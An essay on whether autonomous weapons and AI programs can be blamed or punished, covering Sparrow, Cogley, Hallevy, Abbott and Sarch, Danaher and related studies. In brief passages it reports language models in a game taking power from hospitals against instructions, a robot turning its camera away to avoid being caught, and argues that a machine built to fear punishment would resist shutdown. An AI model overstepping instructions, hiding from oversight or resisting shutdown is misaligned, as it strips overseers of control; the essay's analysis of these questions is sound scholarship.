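Sparrow holds that anyone who is morally responsible for a wrong must be a fitting target for punishment. Even if the police never catch them, we must be able to imagine punishing them. He can imagine docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it, but he counts these as punishment only if the robot suffers and its suffering moves us as a person's would.

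A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot had friction in its gears, or that it couldn't go online to play chess. Sparrow also asks how we would feel if we learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. If we had really punished the first one, we should feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

This makes human sympathy part of the test, which is a weakness. People could sympathize with a robot that had a convincing face but did not suffer, and they would feel nothing for one that suffered without showing it. Either mistake would be hard to correct without a reliable test for suffering in machines.

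Sparrow then argues that if the robot cannot suffer in the right way, nobody can punish it, and if it can, it is a moral person whose destruction should trouble us as much as a soldier's death. Armies want robots so that they can fight without risking soldiers' lives, and a robot that is a moral person would defeat that purpose.

If the robot could suffer, the main reason for sending it instead of a person would be gone. It might still be worth sending if it were faster or more accurate, since armies already send people who can suffer. But many of those people chose to enlist, while somebody would have built the robot in order to send it.

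Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but they don't understand enough to be responsible for what they do. He expects robots to reach a similar stage and finds it hard to imagine them developing beyond it. An army could still insist on punishing the commanding officer, which would be unfair to the officer, but it would be unfair to the dead if nobody were punished.

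### Three ways to fill the gap

Stephen Kershnar denies that killing in defence of others is wrong just because there is nobody to hold accountable. In his example, which Cogley summarises in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, a person about to die of natural causes may still use force to protect others, even though nobody could hold them accountable afterwards for a mistake. Kershnar adds that if we insist on holding someone accountable, it could be whoever deploys the robot, perhaps under strict liability, which applies even without fault.

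The dying defender is a poor match for the robot, because a person can deserve blame after death. Cogley points out that strict liability gives us somebody to hold accountable, but that person may not deserve it. Still, a government that had to compensate the family of every prisoner its robots killed would have a reason to be careful. Strict liability would then be a penalty, like a parking ticket, rather than a punishment.

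In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) deny that robots create Sparrow's gap. They start with his own comparison to child soldiers. Joseph Kony's militia, the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children, and they have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children committed. Giving a weapon to somebody who is *almost* competent to use it is negligent, like giving a learner driver the keys and staying at home. Simpson and Müller would usually blame senior officers and politicians for a robot's unjust killings.

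This is convincing if the army knew the aircraft was unfit, but less so if the aircraft had passed every reasonable test before it bombed the column. Simpson and Müller draw on engineering for cases where a machine fails despite proper care. Nobody is to blame if a bridge built to a reasonable standard collapses in rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years. Likewise, the maker of a malaria drug may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, but it deserves no blame if such reactions are rare enough.

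They conclude that robots may sometimes kill civilians without anyone being to blame, provided that the robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would and that the risk is as low as is technologically feasible.

They require the risks to be fair, even when lives are saved overall. They illustrate this with 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. The first two policies come from the philosopher James Lenman.

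| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the rest | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it benefits others by making a million people five times more likely to die. Policy G is unequal too, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller think using robots would be like G, because the army's own soldiers would face no risk and enemy civilians would face less than they do now. H would be fairer, but it isn't possible with robots. They favor regulating the robots rather than banning them.

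But robots are like policy G only if they make every group of civilians safer. Suppose a human army would expose 10,000 civilians to a 1% risk of death each, so that about 100 would die. Robots would cut the risk to 0.2% for 9,000 of them but raise it to 3% for 1,000 farmers whose tools look like rifles. Expected deaths would fall to 48, but the farmers would be like the unlucky million in policy F. This would be impermissible under Simpson and Müller's reasoning, so a regulator would have to check the risk for each group as well as the average.

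Their conditions would also have to cover surrendering soldiers, whom they leave out for simplicity. They expect some robots to recognise tanks accurately by heat and shape, but a tank's heat and shape would not show that its crew had surrendered.

Cogley objects that their approach doesn't work for a robot that chooses as freely as a soldier. If a better-trained battalion put civilians at less risk than any before it, and one of its soldiers then committed a war crime, we couldn't tell from the battalion's good record whether that soldier deserved punishment. The objection is fair, but it applies only to robots that don't exist yet. For present weapons and those likely in the near future, Cogley agrees that tolerable risk is the right standard.

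Simpson and Müller answer Sparrow's point about respect by saying that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention, and that people will get used to robots as they got used to artillery. That may be true of people's feelings, but an officer still orders artillery fire, however familiar artillery becomes.

Arkin and colleagues propose assigning responsibility before the mission begins. Their software checks the operator's identity and training, then shows each obligation to use force alongside related cases from the news. The operator must accept each obligation individually, along with any prohibitions that have changed since their training, and then type their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

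Arkin's group tested this with an experimenter posing as a new user. One scenario was based on footage in which a helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man. The software correctly displayed the rules on prisoners. The test didn't measure whether such advice makes operators follow the law more often.

A typed name shows that the operator agreed to take responsibility, but it doesn't give them control over what the aircraft chooses. Consent does make the arrangement fairer if the operator could have refused, but a junior soldier under orders may not feel able to. Arkin and colleagues also leave learning robots out of this part of their argument. People can inspect the beliefs of a robot that doesn't learn, so those who designed, deployed and commanded it are responsible for what it does. That is a good reason to build simpler robots, but it doesn't settle who would be responsible for Sparrow's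 aircraft.

Schieman, who treats war as a collective activity, finds the possibility that many of us share the blame for wrongful killings by machines scarier than the possibility that nobody is to blame.

Diplomats also want people to remain responsible. Countries meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave themselves two more years to work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In September, their expert group had agreed on elements that include human judgment and control, as well as measures on responsibility, according to its chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), keeps states and individuals responsible for their decisions about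 these weapons because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

Sparrow agrees that human approval of every strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubts it would last. Some battles may become too fast for people to follow, and an enemy can attack the communications link between a weapon and its operator. Once one country lets its weapons strike without approval, others will have a strong incentive to do the same. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on software to tell friend from foe.

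### A robot that can answer blame

Cogley agrees with Sparrow that a war crime calls for somebody who deserves punishment, but he thinks the robot could be the one who deserves it. He means future robots, which he says are a long way off.

Cogley starts with what he calls the design argument. People are too unpredictable for a robot to work among them with a fixed set of rules, so it has to learn. Much of what people learn about new social situations comes from other people's criticism, so a useful robot would have to understand blame and respond to it. It would also make mistakes, so it would need a state that makes it revise its judgments afterwards, which he calls "machine guilt".

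A robot has machine guilt if it represents that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and if this representation changes how it rates its possible actions. In Cogley's version of the bombing, enemy soldiers had recently faked a surrender and then opened fire, and the robot had this information when it bombed the surrendering column. Once its commanders blamed it, machine guilt should make it rate attacks on people under a white flag as gravely wrong, even when the enemy has recently faked a surrender.

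Cogley cites Arkin's prototype as an early step towards such a robot. But the prototype never revises its judgments, and Cogley thinks revising them is the most important part of machine guilt.

The design argument is weakest where it moves from correction to blame. A learning robot needs feedback, but engineers can provide it without blaming the robot, for instance by marking a recorded strike as wrong. Cogley himself suggests training a network on battlefield recordings that people have given moral ratings. A robot that works beside soldiers all day might need to understand their anger, but an aircraft that bombs from high altitude probably doesn't.

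Machine guilt wouldn't have to be painful. Cogley would build his robot without the mechanisms that produce pain, and he notes that even people can have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. The robot's abilities would also be narrow. It could distinguish combatants from civilians but not students from professors. He infers that it would have little or no moral status, so an army could send it in a soldier's place.

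Cogley's way out of Sparrow's dilemma depends on separating blame from suffering. He thinks blame has several functions, such as judging that an act was wrong and asking the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot could do wrong, and if it had machine guilt, it could tell its critics that it was revising its judgments. Cogley concludes that such a robot would deserve blame and so would be morally responsible, at least within the field it was built for.

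An acknowledgement alone is easy to produce, as Mistral's unreliable apologies showed. Cogley's robot would do better because its acknowledgement would describe a real change, which engineers could check by testing the robot on similar cases.

But a spelling checker could record a mistake, display a message that it has learned the word and get it right next time, and nobody would say it deserved blame. Cogley could reply that a spelling mistake isn't a moral wrong and that the checker has no concept of seriousness. The robot would then have to understand why killing prisoners is wrong, not just that people rate it badly. Sparrow sets a similar standard when he excuses child soldiers because they don't grasp the full moral meaning of what they do. A robot trained only to sort people into targets and non-targets might know very little about what a death means to a family.

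Blame from the families would also have no effect on the robot. Machine guilt responds to criticism from "relevant personnel", which presumably means the robot's own side. This restriction is understandable, since an enemy could otherwise use false complaints to teach the robot not to shoot. But it excludes the people whom the first step of Sparrow's argument was meant to respect.

### What punishment* would add

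Cogley accepts that punishment may, by definition, have to harm the offender. He therefore uses the term "punishment*" for giving a robot that can't be harmed the same treatment we give a person we punish. For example, an army might destroy or disable the aircraft in a way that expressed condemnation of the bombing.

Cogley argues that punishment* could do the same good as punishment. People punish to deter, to restore trust, to condemn or to teach, and a well-designed robot could learn from its own punishment* and from that of others. If the pain of guilt matters only because it helps people reform, a robot that reforms without it is an improvement. Cogley thinks that just wanting to see the wrongdoer suffer is a bad reason to punish people, too.

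Sparrow assumes that punishment requires suffering because he thinks the most plausible theories of punishment require it, but he concedes in a note that punishment meant as education might not. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what punishment is for. A retributivist who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer will not accept punishment* as a substitute.

Even if punishment* is meant to educate the robot, it's hard to see why the robot would need it. Cogley asks why engineers shouldn't build robots that feel machine guilt and change as soon as somebody tells them they did wrong. He replies that this depends on how closely we want to copy human punishment, and that we might design robots so that we never need to punish* them. He thinks it is enough that they could deserve it and that punishing* them could do some good.

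Suppose an army has 200 aircraft with the same software, and one of them bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. If the army destroys that aircraft and does nothing else, the other 199 may do the same in a similar situation. The army could let them learn from the example, but sending all of them a correction would be easier and more reliable. Once it has done that, destroying the first aircraft does nothing more to prevent another bombing.

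Cogley warns that if it makes no sense to punish* robots, we should closely examine whether it makes sense to punish people. But some reasons for punishing people depend on human limits. An army can't send a soldier a correction, so it has to rely on threats, reproach and prison.

The remaining purpose is to send a message to other people. Cogley says that punishing* the robot would show the enemy that we take their lives seriously. Destroying an expensive aircraft would cost the army money, which would make the message more credible than a free apology. But the army could spend the same money on compensation, which would help the families more.

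On Sparrow's account, the families are also owed an explanation. An inquiry could provide one, and the aircraft's records would be more useful to it than the wreckage. But the army might destroy the robot to protect its officers. Cogley would also punish any programmers or commanders who had acted wrongly, but the army would have to be willing to investigate them. Even all this might not satisfy people who want to see the culprit punished, a problem John Danaher calls the retribution gap.

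### Guilt that engineers can edit

Engineers might be able to change how seriously the robot takes the killing of prisoners, or delete its machine guilt after the bombing. That makes it harder to believe the robot itself deserves blame.

Getting its values from somebody else is not enough to excuse the robot. People don't choose their genes or their upbringing, and we blame them anyway. Similarly, Cogley says it is an open question whether people have the kind of free will that critics say robots lack, so we shouldn't hold robots to a standard that we may not meet ourselves.

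It is more of a problem for blaming the robot if an engineer can still change its values, since parents have no such control over what their adult children care about. If the engineer can see that the robot's values permit it to bomb prisoners, and can change them but doesn't, much of the blame belongs to the engineer. The ability to change the values matters less if the engineer doesn't know about the problem. Similarly, a surgeon who could somehow alter a patient's values would not be to blame for the patient's crimes if there had been no sign that the patient would commit them.

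Engineers can often change a neural network without being able to predict exactly what the change will do. Lindsey noted that alignment training often generalises poorly, so a robot that learned not to bomb soldiers under a white flag might still bomb soldiers with their hands up. Nobody would have chosen that fault, so Sparrow's responsibility gap would reappear. But an army that knew the training was this unreliable would be to blame for using the robot, for the same reason that Simpson and Müller blame people who arm children.

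Cogley's robot could therefore deserve most of the blame only if its makers and commanders had taken reasonable care, its tests had given no warning, and it had understood enough to know that the bombing was wrong. These conditions may be met one day, but no weapon in use now meets them.

Even then, it might be unclear what to punish. The army could restore the aircraft's software from a copy made the day before the bombing, which would have no record of the attack and no guilt about it. Or it could keep the corrected version, which would remember the attack but no longer have the values that led to it. Retributivists would still punish a murderer who had repented, because the same person committed the murder, but it is much less obvious that either version of the software bombed the column.

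## Whether criminal law should reach a program that bought drugs

Sparrow's aircraft is imaginary, but Swiss prosecutors have dealt with a real program that bought illegal drugs. The art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik set up the Random Darknet Shopper in October 2014 and gave it $100 a week in bitcoin, according to CNBC's *Robot Buys Ecstacy With Bitcoin, Gets Arrested*. The program bought items at random from an anonymous online market, and the sellers mailed them to a gallery. Many of the items were fairly tame, such as a pair of trainers and a baseball cap with a hidden camera. But it also bought ten ecstasy tablets for $48 and a false Hungarian passport for $25, prices given in O'Neill's (2015) *Drug-buying robot arrested in Switzerland*.

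On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor's office of St. Gallen seized the program and its purchases. Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015) quotes the official purpose of the seizure as destroying the drugs before they could endanger anybody. This was closer to confiscating a dangerous object than to an arrest, as headlines called it.

Three months later the office returned everything except the ecstasy, which the authorities had tested and destroyed (Gorton, 2015, *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*). The two artists had expected to be charged with drug possession, according to Vice. The prosecutor dropped the case against them, accepting that possessing the drug was a reasonable way to start a public debate, so no court had to decide whether the program had committed a crime.

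### The act and the guilty mind

Most crimes have two elements: a forbidden act, such as buying a drug, and a guilty mind, such as knowing that it is a drug. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, recognises four kinds of guilty mind. A person may cause harm purposely, knowingly (aware that the harm is practically certain), recklessly (consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk) or negligently (missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed).

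The act must also be voluntary. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) notes that this excludes reflexes and anything a person does while asleep. Some minor offences require no guilty mind, but even these require a voluntary act.

The shopper placed the order and paid, so in a loose sense it did the act. A guilty mind is much harder to find, because the program picks items at random and has no need to tell ecstasy from trainers. The artists are a more natural target. They may not have known what would arrive in any given week, but they took an obvious risk by sending a random buyer to a market full of drugs.

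### Hallevy's case for convicting machines

The Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy is probably the best-known defender of convicting machines. He argues that any entity that meets every requirement of an offence is guilty, whether it is a person, a company or an AI. Reason's *Roombas in the Big House?* quotes his reply to the objection that machines aren't human enough: offenders need only some human capabilities. He doesn't think a grasp of good and evil is one of them. The law is similar for people, since a thief who sees nothing wrong with stealing is still guilty of theft.

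Reason also describes the death of Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, in 1979. A robot rolled up behind him and killed him. Its sensors could detect parts of the storage system but apparently not people. Under Hallevy's test, the robot would not be guilty of any crime that requires knowing somebody is there. A jury ordered the robot's maker, Litton Industries, to pay the family $10 million.

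Hallevy thinks people feel safer when everyone around them is subject to criminal law, because anyone outside it has no incentive to obey. That is true of people, but a delivery robot can stop at a red light without that incentive because engineers built it to. He also suggests rehabilitating convicted machines by reprogramming them, and disabling them if that fails. Engineers can do both without a court, as they do when they recall a faulty car, so a conviction would add only a public finding of guilt.

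### What a fine does to a company

Hallevy's best precedent is the conviction of companies, which have no feelings or conscience. The oil company BP, for example, agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and pay over $4 billion after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Hallevy sees no substantive legal difference between convicting a company and convicting an AI.

Fining a company is very different in practice, though, because people lose money when a company is fined. Suppose a company can save €1 million by skipping a safety check, but doing so creates a 20% chance of a €10 million fine. The expected fine is €2 million, so the shareholders have a reason to want the check, and they can replace managers who skip it.

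Now suppose a court can fine only the company's trading program, which has €100,000 in its own account. The court can't collect more than that, however large the fine. The expected loss is now €20,000, so the owner does better to skip the check. Treating the machine as a separate offender has made the owner less careful. Lawmakers could require a bigger deposit, but this would work only because the owner would have more to lose.

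Security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *When Thinking Machines Break the Law* that the legal system mostly works by punishing some offenders to deter others, and that this fails if no punishment makes sense for the offender. He doubts that fining or jailing a machine means anything, and adds that threatening to destroy one is pointless unless somebody has programmed it to preserve itself.

The analogy is also weaker on the guilty mind. A company is made up of people, so a court can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's own. A court could likewise attribute a developer's intentions to an AI, but a developer who intended the harm is already guilty, and prosecuting the developer would be simpler.

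### Crimes without a human culprit

Abbott and Sarch therefore concentrate on what they call Hard AI Crime, in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but the law can't trace the act to anyone's criminal fault. They think such cases are rare. In most of their examples, there is still a person to charge, as the table shows.

| What happens | Who could be guilty |
|---|---|
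| A hacker uses an AI to steal from bank accounts | The hacker |
| Developers foresee a serious, unjustified risk that their system will kill somebody, and release it anyway | The developers |
| Thieves use an AI to steal currency, and it unexpectedly shuts down a power grid | The thieves, for the theft and possibly for the blackout |
| A carefully built program for buying students' class materials learns to order radioactive material, and students die | Nobody |

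The last program is a more innocent version of the Random Darknet Shopper. Its makers had lawful aims and took reasonable care, and nobody could have foreseen what it would learn from students' online discussions. Abbott and Sarch would support convicting the program only if conviction did enough good, broke no basic principle of justice and worked better than the alternatives.

Abbott and Sarch think punishing an AI could do some good. Destroying a harmful AI would deprive its owners and developers of income, which would encourage them and others to be careful. A conviction might also reassure victims that society takes the wrong seriously. But Abbott and Sarch warn that punishing a machine just because people want revenge would be a concession to mob justice.

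They don't expect a conviction to deter other machines, because the systems they had in mind in 2019 didn't respond to criminal law. Current language models can at least read a statute and reason about what might happen to them. This makes deterrence conceivable, but only for a system that would change its behaviour to avoid the penalty.

In the hard cases, it is doubtful that punishment would deter even people. If nobody could have foreseen that the program would order radioactive material, its makers wouldn't know which precaution to take. They could test every program longer or release fewer, which might prevent some disasters but would also delay useful products.

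### Looking for a guilty mind in a machine

The most basic objection is that a machine can't be culpable because it can't weigh reasons. Abbott and Sarch reply that criminal law doesn't require a very deep inquiry into anyone's mind. It condemns people for acting in ways that show too little regard for interests the law protects. If an AI can take account of human interests and legal rules but behaves as though they hardly matter, a court could count that as culpable. Abbott and Sarch mean this only as a legal judgment, whereas Cogley argues that a robot could be morally responsible.

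One way to decide whether a machine intended something is to use the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that someone who intends a result keeps adjusting their behaviour to make it more likely. If a pedestrian steps aside and a driverless car steers after her, that is evidence that the car was aiming at her.

The Random Darknet Shopper fails this test. If the seller had withdrawn the ecstasy, the program would have picked something else. The student shopper might pass if it looked for another supplier whenever one ran out of radioactive material. But this would show only that it intended to buy the material, not that it intended anyone to die. Many recent AI agents would pass for some of their goals, since they try another route when the first one fails.

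A court could test for knowledge in a similar way, by asking whether the machine reports that something is practically certain, changes its plans when it receives contrary information, and acts as if the thing were true. Abbott and Sarch would want several of these signs together. That is wise, because some of the language models in Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment explained their own apologies poorly.

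Lawmakers could avoid the problem by creating offences for machines that require no guilty mind. They would still have to change the rule about voluntary acts, or give machines a legal duty not to cause certain harms and make failing in that duty the offence. Convicting people without fault is usually unjust, but Abbott and Sarch think it wouldn't wrong a machine with no feelings or interests. However, a conviction that doesn't imply fault expresses little condemnation, and expressing condemnation was one of the main reasons for convicting machines.

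### Who really pays

Punishing an AI can be unfair to people even if it can't be unfair to the AI. An innocent owner could lose a rare and expensive robot over a small harm. Abbott and Sarch answer that most punishment hurts innocent people, such as a prisoner's children, and that courts could reduce the damage by ordering a machine to be reprogrammed instead of destroyed.

This answer undermines the case for deterrence. The prospect of a loss makes owners careful, but the loss also makes the punishment unfair when they did nothing wrong. If a court protected innocent owners from every loss, they would have no reason to take more care.

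Another objection is that investigators who look hard enough will always find someone at fault, such as a programmer who was briefly inattentive or a manager who set the wrong priority. Abbott and Sarch reply that a decent legal system shouldn't make every small lapse a crime, because enforcing such laws would be far too intrusive. Some serious harms will therefore have no human culprit. But this is at least as good a reason to treat those harms as accidents as it is to convict a machine.

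It is also debatable whether anything done to an AI would be punishment. Abbott and Sarch use Hart's definition, which requires consequences that people *normally* consider unpleasant, so a prisoner who enjoys prison is still being punished. They suggest that shutting down an AI might qualify in the same way. If not, a court could convict a machine without punishing it, and the people who had agreed to take responsibility for it might bear the sentence.

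### Why Abbott and Sarch decide against it

Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI isn't justified, although they think the theory can be made to work. Trials would need difficult expert evidence about how a system worked. The law would also have to make the AI a legal person, meaning something that can have legal rights or duties of its own.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots, mainly as a way to handle compensation. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter. Legal personality could give a machine duties without rights, but Abbott and Sarch fear that rights would follow, as they did for American companies, which have won protection for political spending and religious belief. Hallevy accepts that rights would come with legal personality. He told Reason that companies can even sue their own shareholders,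 so by his analogy a robot might one day sue its owner.

Abbott and Sarch prefer new offences for people who use AI maliciously or recklessly, or who fail to design, test and monitor it properly. They would also have the law name a Responsible Person for each system, who would have to supervise it and could be prosecuted for neglecting to do so. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, or the developer if there was no owner, or the user if nobody could identify the developer.

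They have serious reservations about convicting a Responsible Person who did nothing wrong, and would rather leave such cases to civil law. Users, owners or developers could pay a small tax into a fund for victims. The United States already compensates people injured by certain vaccines in this way, regardless of fault.

This scheme would be simple to apply to the Random Darknet Shopper, because the artists built it, ran it and could have stopped it. With the student shopper, though, if the Responsible Person had taken proper care, the families would get money but no one would be convicted. Simpson and Müller accept the same outcome for a well-tested military robot. That seems reasonable here too, unless such deaths became common. Abbott and Sarch say the balance might change if Hard AI Crimes happened every day instead of once a decade.

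### Guilt as something society ascribes

Abbott and Sarch would use legal fictions to give a machine a guilty mind. In *Guilty Robots?* (2018), Simmler and Markwalder argue that human guilt already depends on something similar. In traditional theory, a guilty person could have chosen otherwise, but no court can prove that anyone has free will. In their view, courts rely on the freedom that people ascribe to one another in everyday life, and people might one day ascribe it to robots.

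Their theory depends on two ways of reacting to disappointment. If a vending machine keeps your coin, you learn not to use it again. If a shopkeeper keeps your change, you insist that shopkeepers shouldn't do that, however often it happens. In this theory, criminal law exists to support the second reaction by punishing offenders, which shows everyone that the rule still holds. A robot could therefore be guilty only once people insisted that it obey the law, rather than just learning to avoid the robot.

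Simmler and Markwalder think companies have already reached this point and robots haven't. On their view, lawmakers can't make a robot guilty just by declaring it an "electronic person", because the status has to reflect how people already treat it. Punishment also doesn't require the robot to suffer, because what matters is the message to everybody else. This is almost the reverse of Sparrow's view that nobody can punish a robot unless its suffering moves us.

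One problem is that manufacturers can influence what people ascribe to robots. Simmler and Markwalder cite an experiment in which people avoided lying to a humanoid robot because they didn't want to hurt its feelings. A company could give a robot sad eyes and an apologetic voice, and customers might then blame the robot for a fault in its brakes. Simmler and Markwalder insist that ascription isn't arbitrary, since it has to serve the purpose of criminal law. But blaming whoever could fix the brakes would protect a rule about safe brakes better than blaming the robot.

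### Blocking a machine's goals

In *Officer, arrest that robot!*, the entrepreneur and writer Jerry Kaplan (2015) looks for a punishment that would matter to the machine itself. He imagines a home robot on its way to buy its owner a coffee. The robot has recently watched a crowd cheer a man for stopping a purse snatcher. It now sees a couple arguing over the car keys, mistakes the man for a thief when he takes the woman's purse, and wrestles him to the ground.

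In the story, a judge finds that neither the owner nor the manufacturer is to blame. He relies on the American slave codes, which treated enslaved people as property but held them, not their owners, responsible for crimes. He orders the robot's memory erased and gives the robot to the injured man for a year. The slave codes are a disturbing precedent for anyone who thinks robots might one day deserve rights, and they also show how blaming the property can protect the owner.

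Kaplan admits that this sentence mainly punishes the owner. He proposes instead that courts interfere with a machine's ability to achieve its goals, as a fine interferes with a company's ability to make money. A machine that pursues its goals rationally would change its behaviour to avoid this interference, perhaps after seeing what happened to other copies of itself.

Punishment could deter a machine that plans ahead and can predict the penalty. It would not change the Random Darknet Shopper, which would still pick items at random after a month in custody. The judge's sentence for the coffee robot, wiping its memory, would defeat the purpose because it would erase any record of the punishment along with the bad lesson about purse snatchers.

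A more serious worry is that a machine that can be deterred this way has a reason to avoid being caught, as did the robot that turned its camera away in the earlier example. If engineers gave a machine a strong wish to keep operating so that courts could threaten it, they would also give it a reason to resist being switched off, and that risk seems to outweigh the benefit of being able to punish it.

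### The people around the machine

In practice, prosecutors will usually look for a human defendant. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Hörnle treats deliberately using a robot to commit a crime as the easy case, because the robot is a tool like a gun. Accidents are harder because a prosecutor must show what caused the harm and what a careful person would have done differently.

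Hörnle thinks the standard of care for manufacturers and programmers should take into account the good that robots do. A rule that made every accident a crime would discourage useful products, such as cars that reduce road deaths. Courts could treat exposing the public to a robot that learns in unpredictable ways as negligent in itself. She considers this reasonable when such robots are new, but in the longer term she prefers strict licensing and compensation that doesn't require proof of fault.

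Users and supervisors face a different problem, because they may not understand the machine they are supposed to control. In work on surgical robots that Hörnle discusses, Janneke de Snaijer finds that Swiss law expects surgeons to use new technology but gives them an unreasonable degree of responsibility for its actions. If fault is spread across too many people, the company may be the better defendant. Hörnle reports Thomas Weigend's proposal to treat a robot's conduct as the company's own if someone acting for the company was at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot.

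Hörnle doesn't rule out convicting robots. A robot that could understand blame, explain its choices and adjust its conduct would differ from the animals and small children whom courts excuse. But she doubts that punishment would deter it. Greed or emotion often tempts people away from what they know is right, whereas she expects a robot to have trouble working out what is right.

That expectation looks less safe now. Some of the language models in Mohammadi and Yavari's game took power from hospitals despite clear instructions not to. But a model that breaks a rule may not respond to punishment as a tempted person would, and its developers can retrain it. Hörnle herself wonders whether the public would see a trial with no real penalty as pointless, or even a travesty.

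### Where the law stands now

In the United States, Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects, and Utah barred government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person in 2024. A court would normally need a legal person to convict, so these laws are an obstacle to Hallevy's proposal, but they don't protect the people who build or use the machine.

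Scholars have also considered a machine's legal duties separately from its punishment. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and that developers should design agents used in high-stakes work to refuse illegal orders. They point out that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language, so engineers don't have to translate each law into code. A shopping program built this way would refuse to buy the ecstasy, which would prevent more harm than convicting it afterwards, as long as its training held up in unfamiliar situations.

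The European Union's AI Act also puts the duties on developers, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider neglected its duties and one of its AI agents hacked somebody else's computers, the Commission could fine the company, which has money to lose and can change how it contains its agents.

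## Whether punishing a machine satisfies people

A fine can make a company more careful, but the people its machine hurt may still want to see a culprit suffer. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that this wish will often go unmet when autonomous machines cause harm, because nobody will deserve to suffer for it. He calls this problem a retribution gap.

### Why the wish to punish may go unmet

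Danaher starts with evidence from psychology that people will pay to punish someone who breaks their group's rules, and that they usually match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is, even if they say they only want deterrence. He argues that as robots do more of the world's work, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish for it.

Like Sparrow, he doubts that either the robot or its makers will be suitable targets. The makers might still deserve some blame, but a large team would share it. Each of a hundred engineers might deserve a mild rebuke without any of them deserving prison.

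Strict liability or an insurance fund could still pay the victims, but money may not be enough. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer and were not content with fines on banks.

A strict retributivist could reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but worries that people who still want someone punished might turn on a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. Danaher also thinks the gap could help opponents of retribution persuade people to focus on preventing harm.

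Experiments could test each part of this argument.

| If Danaher is right | Evidence against him |
|---|---|
| People want to punish someone when a machine does harm | They treat the harm as a breakdown |
| They want this because the offender deserves it | They lose interest once engineers fix the fault |
| Punishing the machine leaves them unsatisfied | They feel as satisfied as after punishing a person |
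| The unmet wish does damage | They accept the outcome and still trust the courts |

If punishing the manufacturer satisfied people, their wish would be met, but a blameless manufacturer would have become the scapegoat.

### Do people want to punish machines?

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that a hidden researcher controlled. At the end, participants could win $20 by finding at least seven items in a room within two minutes. They all succeeded, but Robovie said they had found only five.

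Robovie then added "Sorry about that", according to the script in *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013), repeating what it had said earlier after a failed joke about the participant's shoes. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports that most participants argued with Robovie and some accused it of lying or cheating.

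In interviews afterwards, 65% of the 40 participants held Robovie accountable to some degree. With a sample this small, the true figure for students like them could easily be anywhere from 50% to 80%. On average, participants held Robovie less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine.

Participants in this study thought they had really lost money, which is an advantage. But a person can hold a robot accountable without wanting to punish it. The interviewers asked whether participants could forgive Robovie if it upset them, but every participant had heard the same apology, so the study can't show whether apologising helped.

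*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an older experiment in which people punished a computer. After a program gave them an unfair share of some money, participants would give up part of their own reward if the computer also got less. They later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans directly about punishment in an online survey, and found similar results in a representative sample of 244. Each participant in the main survey read about a harm in medicine or war. The agent responsible was an AI program, a robot or a person, and was either supervised or fully autonomous. Participants rated the agent on a four-point scale, which ran from 0 to 3, judging by the averages.

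| Average rating | AI programs and robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of what it did | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants were sharply divided over punishing machines, which the average of 1.42 obscures. The standard deviation was 1.28, higher than the 1.12 that an even spread across the four answers would produce. Many participants must therefore have chosen either no punishment or the maximum.

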